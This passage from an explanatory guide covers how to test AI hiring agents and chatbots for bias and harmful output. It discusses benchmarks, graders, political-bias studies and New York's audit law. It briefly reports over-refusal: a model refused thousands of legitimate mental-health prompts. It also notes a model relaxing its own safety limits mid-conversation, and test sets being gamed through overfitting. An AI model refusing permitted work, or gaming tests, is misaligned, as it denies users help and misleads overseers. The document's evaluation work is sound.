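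Only part of the increase is likely to come from ethnicity, because any rewording of a transcript, including the added words, flips some answers. Making the worker sound more or less formal, with no hint of ethnicity, flipped 7.1% of the answers. The researchers used another model to check that each altered transcript kept its meaning, and it rejected 20% of those altered for ethnicity or religion, which suggests that it is hard to change a cue and nothing else.

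Like Morla and colleagues, they measured noise by repeating identical inputs. After subtracting that noise, Claude Sonnet 4 responded more to changes in the profile than DeepSeek-R1 did, by about four percentage points against two. Without the subtraction, DeepSeek-R1 would look twice as biased, because it flipped 10.9% of its answers when the profile changed and Claude flipped 5.4%. But DeepSeek-R1 also flipped 9.0% of its answers on identical inputs, compared with 1.3% for Claude.

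The largest effect came from earlier coaching notes, not from identity. When the researchers put these notes in front of the transcript, 16.4% of the answers changed with the content of the notes. If a prejudiced supervisor wrote the notes, the prejudice would probably carry over into the new assessment, and a test that changed only names would not detect it.

The choice of groups also matters. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 car-insurance claims, each with a photograph of the damage, and asked how much to pay. They varied the claimant's gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified), whether the claim included a name, and whether it included a written account of the accident, for a total of 133,248 assessments.

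With both the name and the account included, no model treated men and women significantly differently, so all six would have passed an ordinary audit comparing the two. But when the name was present, GPT-4o offered $128 to $288 more to claimants who had not specified a gender. Without the name, that difference disappeared, and GPT-4o favoured non-binary claimants over men instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed some significant differences, and the other three models showed none. An insurer should therefore test every option its form offers, including a blank.

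### Why the direction differs between studies

Three hiring studies all put a group of men last, but they disagree about that group's race. In the largest, An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 randomly generated CVs. According to Huang and colleagues, the models preferred women but penalised Black men. Karvonen and Marks put those differences at one or two percent, and found much larger gaps in favour of Black candidates and women in their own tests. In AgentFairBench, white men came last.

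Outside hiring, the pattern can reverse. DeepSeek and Gemini recommended less urgent care for women. Morla and colleagues also cite an audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in which names associated with Black women received the least advantageous advice across 42 prompts.

One likely reason is that the tasks differ. Developers know that journalists and regulators test hiring decisions, and their post-training may have pushed models towards favouring women and minorities in those decisions without changing what the models learned about chest pain from medical writing. This is a guess, though it fits the finding of Bone and colleagues that post-training moved preferences by race and sex in different directions in different models. The models in these studies also come from different developers and years. In the insurance study, GPT-4o showed seven significant differences and its successor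 GPT-5 showed one, so an upgrade can change a test's result.

Two models with the same bias may respond to different cues. When Young and Matthews changed only the stated sex and kept the name the same, DeepSeek rated women as less urgent 1.57 times as often as men. Gemini showed a preference only when both the name and the stated sex changed. Deleting names from patient records would therefore probably do little to reduce DeepSeek's bias. The result for Gemini is less certain, because the researchers ran this extra test through a different online service from the main one, which can itself change a model's answers.

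Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' main measures don't account for direction, so their flip rates can't support or contradict a claim about which groups are disadvantaged. When six groups differ by only a point or two, the lowest-ranked group will often change from one set of names to the next.

A company therefore cannot use these studies to find out which group its own agent disfavours, and has to test the agent instead.

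### Testing with realistic context

The test also has to include the deployer's own text, because Karvonen and Marks found bias when they added company details and a strict hiring target. Two earlier teams, testing without such details, had concluded that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias by race and sex. One team, led by Alex Tamkin, used short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and the other used real CVs.

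Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions against discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. Their main results are averages over all four, so one badly worded instruction doesn't explain the failure, though one of the four may have worked better than the average.

An instruction can also make a model's decisions less consistent. In the triage study, telling the models to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews conclude that the instruction made these models more sensitive to sex. They didn't repeat identical records with the instruction in place, though, so the extra flips could be mostly noise. Mistral's flips were divided almost evenly between women and men, which points to noise, but GPT-4.1 Nano now rated men as less urgent more often than women.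 Either explanation would be a problem for a hospital, because about a third of its ratings would depend on which copy of a record it submitted.

AgentFairBench's profiles are 40 to 75 words long and don't mention an employer's culture or hiring targets, so the small gaps it found are weak evidence of how the supermarket's agent will behave. The chain can use the same statistical methods, but it has to write full-length applications and test the agent on them with its real job description, its notes on past managers and its cut-off of 72.

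The search for a public professional profile is harder to include, because invented applicants don't have one. If the search runs normally, the agent will find either nothing or a real person with the same name. Testers could replace the search with a stand-in that returns the same page for every copy in a matched set. The comparison would be fair, but it wouldn't show whether the agent finds the wrong person more often for some names than for others. Testing that would require a separate test, perhaps with volunteers who have real profiles.

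Testing with matched profiles costs little. A full run of AgentFairBench on Haiku makes 1,080 calls and costs about $2.20. The supermarket's agent does more work on each application, but 648 test runs are only about a sixth of the 4,000 applications it handles in one round of hiring. The chain would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the instructions or the developer changed the model.

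## Testing open-ended replies and monitoring live use

Matched profiles work best when an agent returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. The supermarket's agent also writes reasons, sends emails and answers applicants' questions, and it rarely words a reply the same way twice. A tester has to turn those replies into numbers before comparing them. Developers often avoid the problem by giving the model multiple-choice questions, whose answers a simple program can mark.

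### Question benchmarks

The best-known set of such questions is BBQ, on which GPT-4 did well while still recommending white candidates for the executive post. The following item is invented but follows BBQ's pattern:

> A 24-year-old and a 71-year-old started work at the same supermarket on Monday. Who had trouble with the new tills?

The model can choose the 24-year-old, the 71-year-old or "not enough information", and here only the last is right. A second version adds the missing information, such as "The 24-year-old had to ask for help twice." Other versions ask who learned the tills quickly, so a model can't do well by always naming the same person.

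BBQ has one score for each version. When the story contains the answer, the score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

The bias score is 1 if every answer that names a person fits the stereotype, −1 if none does, and 0 if the two kinds of answer are equally common. When the story doesn't settle the question, the score is multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 200 such questions and wrongly names a person in 20, 15 times in line with the stereotype and 5 times against it. Its score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A score near zero can mean that the model rarely guesses, or that it guesses often but about equally in both directions.

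Scores on fairness tests change with the layout of the questions, though they shouldn't. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Tang, Truong and colleagues at Stanford tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the possible answers in eleven ways (with letters, numbers, bullets and so on) and had the model give its reasons either before or after its answer, making 22 formats. They ran each format five times, on BBQ and on the difference-awareness questions of Wang and colleagues. For each model and category of question, they calculated how much of the variation among the 110 scores came from the format.

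| Score | Median share of variance due to format | Cases with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, story contains the answer | 0.55 | 106 of 117 |
| BBQ, story leaves it open | 0.61 | 95 of 117 |
| Makes a distinction when it should | 0.90 | 103 of 104 |
| Makes only appropriate distinctions | 0.85 | 101 of 104 |

Some of each share would appear even if format had no effect, because 22 averages of five random numbers will differ by chance. Pure noise would give a share of about 0.19, so the medians are still high. But the only other source of variance is the difference between repeated runs, so format can account for a large share even when it barely changes the score.

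On questions about sexual orientation where the story contained the answer, the open-weight model GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another. Tang and colleagues count this as one of several reversals of direction. Since 0.005 is practically zero, it would be safer to say that changing the format can make a bias disappear. None of the extreme BBQ scores they report for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 changes sign, although Claude's score on open questions about age ranged from 0.19 to 0.39.

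Model rankings also changed, which is unsurprising when many scores are close to zero, but large differences between models remained. On the open age questions, Llama 3.3's lowest score (0.33) was nearly twice Phi-4's highest (0.18).

The choice of questions may also have affected the results. When the story contained the answer, all 13 models had their largest score above zero for gender identity and below zero for sexual orientation. The models may all share those leanings, but the researchers drew only 200 questions per category. If the stereotyped answer was correct for more than half of them, even a model that answered every question correctly would score above zero. A company that uses BBQ should therefore report the range of scores across several formats, and compare two versions of its agent only on the same questions in the same format.

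As an alternative, the researchers had two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question. They told one copy it was, for example, a Black physician, and gave the other no identity. When the copies disagreed, the researchers recorded whether either adopted the other's answer in the next round. They compared only set-ups that differed in a single respect, such as "Black" in one and "white" in the other. The experiment produced 8 million synthetic conversations from eight open-weight models.

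In some models, copies told they were Black, older or female changed their answers less often than copies told they were white, young or male. Six such differences, mostly in the Ministral and Qwen families, were significant on all three benchmarks. GLM 4.7 Flash conceded more often to a copy described to it as Black than to one described as white.

A result that recurs on three benchmarks is more convincing than a single score. However, the researchers used one format throughout, arguing that its effect cancels out because both sides of each comparison share it. That is true only if the format affects both sides equally, which they did not test. The copies could see only the previous round, unlike people in a real conversation, and the study included no commercial models. As in earlier role-playing studies, the models played members of each group rather than judging them.

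### Weighting tests by harm

A model may treat groups evenly in conversation and unevenly in a clinic. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, scored eight models on twelve datasets from nine areas of use. They gave a weight of 3 to medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, 2 to education, recommendations and translation, and 1 to news summaries and general chat. Each dataset d gives a score s from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fairer models, and the total is

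HALF = 100 × Σ(w_d × s_d) / Σ w_d

The researchers report that weighting changes the ranking substantially and that GPT-4.1 falls from second place. But their "unweighted" figures match the BBQ scores in every row, so they seem to have compared the weighted total with BBQ alone. The middle column below instead shows the plain average of their twelve scores.

| Model | BBQ alone | Average of twelve datasets | Weighted by harm |
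|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 55 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

The weights barely change the ranking, swapping only two pairs of models that were nearly level. Testing in more areas makes a large difference. GPT-4.1 comes second on BBQ but fifth across all twelve datasets, and it scored 0.68 on recruitment but 0.10 on one of the mental-health datasets. The recruitment scores are more useful to the supermarket than any total. They range from 0.71 for Claude and o4-mini to 0.13 for the smallest Llama.

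Two of the results show how a fairness score can mislead. On legal cases, the Llama models changed their predictions least when the people's demographics changed, but they also predicted very poorly. A model can score well on this measure by ignoring most of a case, including the claimant's sex. On a dataset of messages about stress, Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, including legitimate ones that mentioned a minor or a teenager, and Mekky and colleagues scored the empty replies as unfair. They attribute the refusals to safety filters rather than demographic bias, but teenagers who get no reply are worse off whatever the cause.

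### Comparing written replies

Researchers usually test free text by sending matched requests and comparing the replies instead of scores. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) puts a description of the user's age, gender or nationality before each request. It sorts the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and answers, then measures their sentiment, politeness and hedging. Two applicants who ask the supermarket's agent about night shifts might both get an answer, but one answer could be much more guarded.

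Another method measures how far apart two replies are in meaning. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) applied this method to feedback on student essays. Swapping words such as "he" and "she" in an essay changed the feedback by a small to medium amount. The distance alone can't show whether the new feedback was worse, so someone still has to read it.

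Singapore's government has had a free-text tool, Appraiser, audited in this way. Appraiser drafts teachers' testimonials for students, according to *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* by GovTech, the government's technology agency. Universities and scholarship boards read these testimonials, so biased wording could keep a student from getting a place.

Before the wider release, the assurance company Resaro generated testimonials for invented students with varied achievements, activities and personal qualities. As *Resaro's Bias Audit* explains, the company measured each text's sentiment and formality, and sorted its adjectives into seven categories linked to gender stereotypes, including assertiveness, leadership and concern for others. It then fitted a regression for each measure, roughly of the form

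measure = a + b × gender + c × race + d × achievements and qualities

Here, b is the remaining difference between boys and girls with similar records. This method can detect a tendency to call girls "caring" and boys "decisive", but it would probably miss a testimonial that left out a girl's mathematics prize. The auditors also found invented facts in a small proportion of testimonials and some misunderstanding of the local context, which the agency then addressed.

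*Resaro's Bias Audit* gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large a bias it might have missed. Resaro acknowledges that real teachers may use the tool differently from its testers, and that changes in the model or the students will require more regular audits. Part of the work is now easier to repeat because GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* includes a test with 3,520 synthetic student profiles in which only the name suggests gender and ethnicity.

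### Graders and their errors

Adjectives and sentiment are easy to count, but they leave out most of what makes one reply more useful than another. Human graders can judge that, but they are slow and cost money, so developers often use a second language model with written marking instructions, known as a model grader. Some of the most detailed public evidence on model graders comes from tests of political even-handedness.

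*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) compared six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded the replies on whether both were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model had refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported scores for two newer Claude models, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

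Since the grader was one of the models under test, the company also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. However, chance alone can produce high agreement. If two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake.

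The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply politely called the issue complex but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's judgment seems more sensible, but the marking instructions, which a person has to write, should have specified how to grade such cases.

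A company can correct for a grader's errors once it has measured them. Suppose the supermarket's staff read a few hundred replies without seeing the applicants' names. They find that the grader catches a share c of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If the true share of bad replies is t, the grader will flag g = c × t + f × (1 − t), so

t = (g − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad replies, wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, and flags 6.7% of replies overall. Then only 2% of replies are bad, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are acceptable. Staff should measure how often the grader misses bad replies and how often it flags acceptable ones, separately for each group. If it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies to one group and 8% to another, the results will show a difference between the groups when both receive bad replies at the same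 rate and the grader catches them equally often.

### What counts as neutral

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, describes a test that defines bias differently. It has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each reply for bias from 0 to 1, checking for dismissal of the user's view, amplification of it, personal opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts biased the replies more than charged conservative ones. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, scored above zero.

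In 2026 the Washington Post tested six models and got much less favourable results, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions one after another.

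| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80.0% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, because few Republicans would defend the answer that the Post had counted as right-leaning. The essay's author, who used model graders and checked samples by hand, then graded the remaining replies more strictly. Of GPT-5.5's replies, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, although most of them presented both sides. The share of these replies counted as biased therefore rises from 15.8% to 72.6% when bias is defined as preferring one side rather than leaving out the other.

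Other researchers define political bias differently. According to Harrison (2025), the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors measured the slant that users perceive and found that people overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested chatbots with political quizzes and concluded that nobody can remove political bias entirely. Paired prompts also assume two sides, but eleven parties competed in Japan's 2026 election, which Miyazaki and Hall studied.

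Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. The Decoder also reasonably objects to treating all positions alike, since some contradict scientific evidence. The supermarket has a smaller version of this problem if applicants ask its agent whether they should join a union. The company has an interest in the answer, so it should decide what a fair reply would contain before it runs the test, and publish the test's wording with the score.

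### Testing for harmful outputs

The supermarket needs a written policy that defines harmful outputs so that it can catch harmful replies that go to everyone, such as the advice to stop taking prescription medicines. The policy might forbid giving medical advice, making unsupported claims about an applicant, and disclosing anyone else's application. It should also cover the agent's actions, such as sending emails, so testers need a copy of the system in which those emails are not delivered.

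The policy must also cover partial help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a reply in which the model refused to give a drug dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counts such procedural detail as a failure, even though many of the replies discouraged drug use. A clinic that offers harm reduction might count the same reply as a success, which would give the same model a lower failure rate.

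Testers need both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone. The table gives some results for Fable 5.1. The first column covers the model without standing instructions, as a company building an agent on it would receive it, and the second covers Anthropic's own chat service.

| Test | No standing instructions | Anthropic's chat service |
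|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Legitimate requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages: harmless replies | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

A deployer writes its own instructions, so it can't assume that its agent will match the second column. The last two rows also show that a test of single messages can give a more reassuring result than a test of longer conversations. Part of the gap is due to the two tests' different marking rules, but reviewers did notice the model relaxing limits it had set earlier in a conversation.

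Many harmful answers come from ordinary questions. For example, someone who asks when to register and gets the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote. For ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), testers put 15 ordinary questions about voting to six developers' chatbots for each US state they covered, along with five adversarial prompts about disputed claims.

### What zero failures means

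When a test finds no failures at all, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, this gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%. An agent that answers 200,000 questions a year could pass such a test perfectly and still give about 200 harmful answers a year. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in an election test that Anthropic reported in April 2026. By the same calculation, its failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.5%.

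The calculation requires the trials to be independent. If the supermarket runs 300 prompts ten times each, and the agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 300 would, and the limit is closer to 1%.

The prompts must also resemble those that people send. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of adversarial prompts and 0.02% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a hundred is adversarial, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, but a test set with equal numbers of each would show 2.5%. The risk from a determined attacker needs a separate estimate, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

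### When to test again

A test result applies to the agent as it was when it was tested. Anthropic runs its political and election tests before each model launch, but a deployer can change an agent's behaviour at any time by editing its instructions. The following routine would suit the supermarket.

| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests, on the old and new versions side by side |
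| New instructions or cut-off | Matched profiles and harmful-output tests |
| New tool or data source | The same, plus cases in which the tool returns a wrong or empty result |
| Complaint | The original case many times, then close variations of it |
| Fixed date, such as every three months | The stable and fresh test sets, and a review of live use |

The fixed date is necessary because the developer may update a hosted model without telling its customers, and applicants change too. Running the same few dozen cases every night would give an earlier warning.

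The supermarket should keep one fixed test set and write a new one for each round of testing. Only the fixed set allows a fair comparison with last year. But people will gradually adjust the agent until it passes those cases, and published cases can end up in a model's training data. If the agent keeps improving on the fixed set but not on the new ones, the improvement probably isn't real.

Anthropic routinely updates its own test sets, so older models' scores differ from one system card to the next. It therefore shows older models' results on the current tests beside the new model's.

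When a company reruns the same test cases, it can compare the number that newly fail (b) with the number that newly pass (c). The statistic z = (b − c)/√(b + c) shows whether the change is larger than chance would explain. With 18 new failures and 6 new passes among 600 cases, the failure rate rises by only two percentage points, but z is about 2.4, so the deterioration is probably real. A company that runs this test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and can repeat the test on more cases before it acts.

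### Monitoring live use

Testers can't think of everything applicants will write, so the supermarket also has to look at real replies. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often something goes wrong, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing one. Reviewers are more likely to find faults in complaints, scores close to 72 and decisions that the recruiter overruled. They should leave these cases out of the estimated rate, because cases chosen for being suspicious would bias it.

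A model grader can read every reply, while people check all the replies it flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is easy to neglect, but it is needed to find out what the grader misses.

OpenAI applied its political test to a sample of live traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. Because most conversations aren't about politics, the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were political, it could be as high as 1%. The low figure suggests that the grader rarely flagged unbiased replies, but it doesn't show how many biased replies the grader missed.

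### When group membership is unknown

To compare how an agent treats different groups in live use, a company has to know who belongs to which group. Companies often don't know, and applicants have good reason not to tell them. Most applicants in the pymetrics records did not give their race. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, for example if people who expect discrimination leave the question blank.

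The company could guess people's groups from their names or addresses, but wrong guesses usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an agent selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.6. If the groups are the same size and a random fifth of the guesses about each are wrong, the measured rates will be 46% and 34%, and the ratio will be 0.74. Guesses based on names can also make the gap look larger than it is, if the agent marks down people whose names sound foreign and the company uses the same names to assign groups.

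Asking people directly is more accurate. The supermarket could send applicants a voluntary survey after the decision and have an outside body store the answers where neither the agent nor the recruiter can see them. The company would receive only totals for groups above a minimum size. Applicants may reasonably doubt that their answers will stay private, and European data-protection law restricts the use of information about race and health. The minimum size also hides the smallest groups, for which the company already has the least evidence.

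Some characteristics are visible in the conversation. ISD compared chatbots' replies in English and Spanish, which required no personal data. The supermarket could compare its agent's accuracy across languages every month, though language is only a rough guide to ethnicity.

The supermarket could also replay a sample of real applications in a separate copy of the system, changing only the name, and compare the scores. It wouldn't need to know anyone's race or sex, and the test would use real career histories instead of invented ones. The supermarket would still need a lawful basis for using the applications this way. Because only the name changes, the test would miss a penalty for Mohammed's nine years in a family grocery.

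## Transparency reports and what they disclose

The supermarket chain's staff could run all of these tests and tell nobody the results. Mohammed, journalists and other employers considering buying the agent can't test it themselves, so they depend on transparency reports, in which companies publish a system's purpose, tests, known limits and incidents. Few laws specify what these reports must contain. New York City was the first place to make employers publish bias audits of hiring software, and researchers have since learned a good deal from what employers there published and left out.

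### Four kinds of document

People use "transparency report" for several documents with different authors and readers.

| Document | Who produces it | What it covers | What Mohammed could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, when it releases a model or agent | Tests and safeguards of one version, usually before a deployer has added anything | How the underlying model did on general tests |
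| Audit summary | An outside auditor, for a deployer or supplier to publish | How groups of applicants, or test cases, fared | Whether people like him get fewer interviews, if the data come from this chain |
| Periodic company report | A developer or deployer, on a schedule | Incidents, policies and changes over a period | Whether the company has found similar faults before |
| Notice | The deployer, for each person affected | The fact that software is assessing them, and sometimes what it looks at | That an agent scored him |

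None of these can replace the others. Even an excellent system card may be of little use to Mohammed, because the developer finished it before the chain added its culture statement and cut-off. A notice reaches the right person but rarely contains any results.

A periodic report lets a company revise a judgement after a launch. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons. It had become less certain after several companies' models, or its own, misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. A deployer could likewise revise a claim about bias after a run of complaints.

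### What a useful report contains

Suppose the chain publishes this sentence: "We regularly test our hiring agent for bias, and it treats all candidates fairly." Nobody outside the company can check it. Now suppose it publishes this instead:

> In October 2026 we tested version 4.1 of the agent, with its profile search switched off, on 200 invented applications for store-manager jobs. We submitted each one three times under names from each of six groups. Applications with South Asian men's names scored 1.2 points lower on average than the same applications with white men's names (95% interval 0.7 to 1.7). The cut-off was 72.

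A reader can tell from the second statement that the gap is small but almost certainly real, and that nobody tested the profile search or looked at age or disability. If white men's scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 8, as in the earlier example, 19.1% of them reach the cut-off, compared with 15.3% of South Asian men. The impact ratio is therefore 0.80, right at the old four-fifths threshold. The second statement is much more useful than the first but much less flattering, which is probably why companies prefer the first.

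A full report would cover ten items.

| Item | What a reader can infer from it | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and tools tested | Whether the results apply to the agent now in use | A new model since the test, or a test without the search tool |
| Intended use | Whether the company tested the task it uses the agent for | A tool tested on office jobs and used to hire store managers |
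| Groups | Which biases the test could have found | Groups nobody tested |
| Test design | Whether the figures come from real applicants, matched profiles or a question benchmark | Other employers' data, or invented data |
| Sample sizes | How small a bias the test could have detected | A "pass" based on a handful of cases |
| Metrics with uncertainty | How large the true gap might be | A metric chosen because it looked good |
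| Failures | What kinds of mistakes the agent makes | Rare, serious errors that disappear in an average |
| Incidents | Whether faults reached real people | Complaints that the company settled quietly |
| Changes since the last report | Whether the agent improved or the test became easier | A dropped test or a deleted result |
| Who checked it | How far to trust everything else | An auditor who saw only what the company chose to supply |

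Readers should treat an item missing from a report as unknown. The company may be hiding it, but a small employer may never have measured it. If the chain reports no incidents, it may have had none, or it may have no way for applicants to complain.

Changes since the last report are easy to leave out, but they can affect how readers interpret the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated list of changes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly, and on 9 September it removed a chart that it thought confusing. OpenAI also warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its new scores with those in older cards, because its graders, data and policies keep changing, so a different score may not reflect a change in the model.

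### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, delayed it twice before it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law covers older scoring software as well as agents, and most of the tools in the published audits are probably not built on language models.

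The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor doesn't have to look at age or disability. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For tools that give scores, auditors use a different rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity when the employer's real cut-off is higher. Suppose the chain has equal numbers of applicants like Matthew, whose scores average 65, and applicants like Mohammed, whose scores average 63, both with a standard deviation of 8. The median is 64. About 55% of the first group and 45% of the second score above it, so the chain would publish a ratio of 0.82. But at its actual cut-off of 72, the shares are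 19.1% and 13.0%, a ratio of 0.68.

The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it must also tell candidates they have a right to opt out by asking for another selection process or an accommodation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, describes a weaker right, under which candidates can ask for an alternative but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. If that reading is correct, Mohammed can be certain of avoiding the agent only if he doesn't apply.

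Employers also decide whether the law covers their software. Under the department's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The supermarket's agent sends rejections that no employee reads, so the chain would have to publish an audit. A rival could buy the same agent, declare that its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight, and publish nothing. Applicants could not find out how much weight the recruiters really gave the score.

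### How many employers published anything

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for employers' audit reports and notices for the *Null Compliance* study, acting as job seekers and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

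These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might have no such tool, not know about the law, or have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have sent its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. The researchers therefore can't count the employers that should comply but don't, a situation they call "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

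The sample leans towards professional jobs, because the researchers mostly chose employers that had hired Cornell graduates. Supermarkets and warehouses might behave differently.

In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths line (a ratio of 0.8), yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found were below it. Before the study began, another employer had removed a report that contained low ratios in two demographic categories.

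Selective publication would explain this contrast, and employers have a good reason to publish selectively. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a plaintiff's lawyers could start building a case from a published ratio below 0.8. The researchers can't prove that employers reasoned this way, partly because the employer that removed its report never answered them.

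Even published audits were hard to find. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often failed. Employers put audits in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Of the documents students thought might be audit reports, only 31% were. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover the tool.

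### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits that each covered one tool and position. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had an audit.

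Many of the audits lacked basic facts about the tool and the people it had assessed.

| Missing information | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Date the employer first used the tool (which the law requires) | 86% |
| Race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| The job or position | 62% |
| Name of the auditor | 3.4% |

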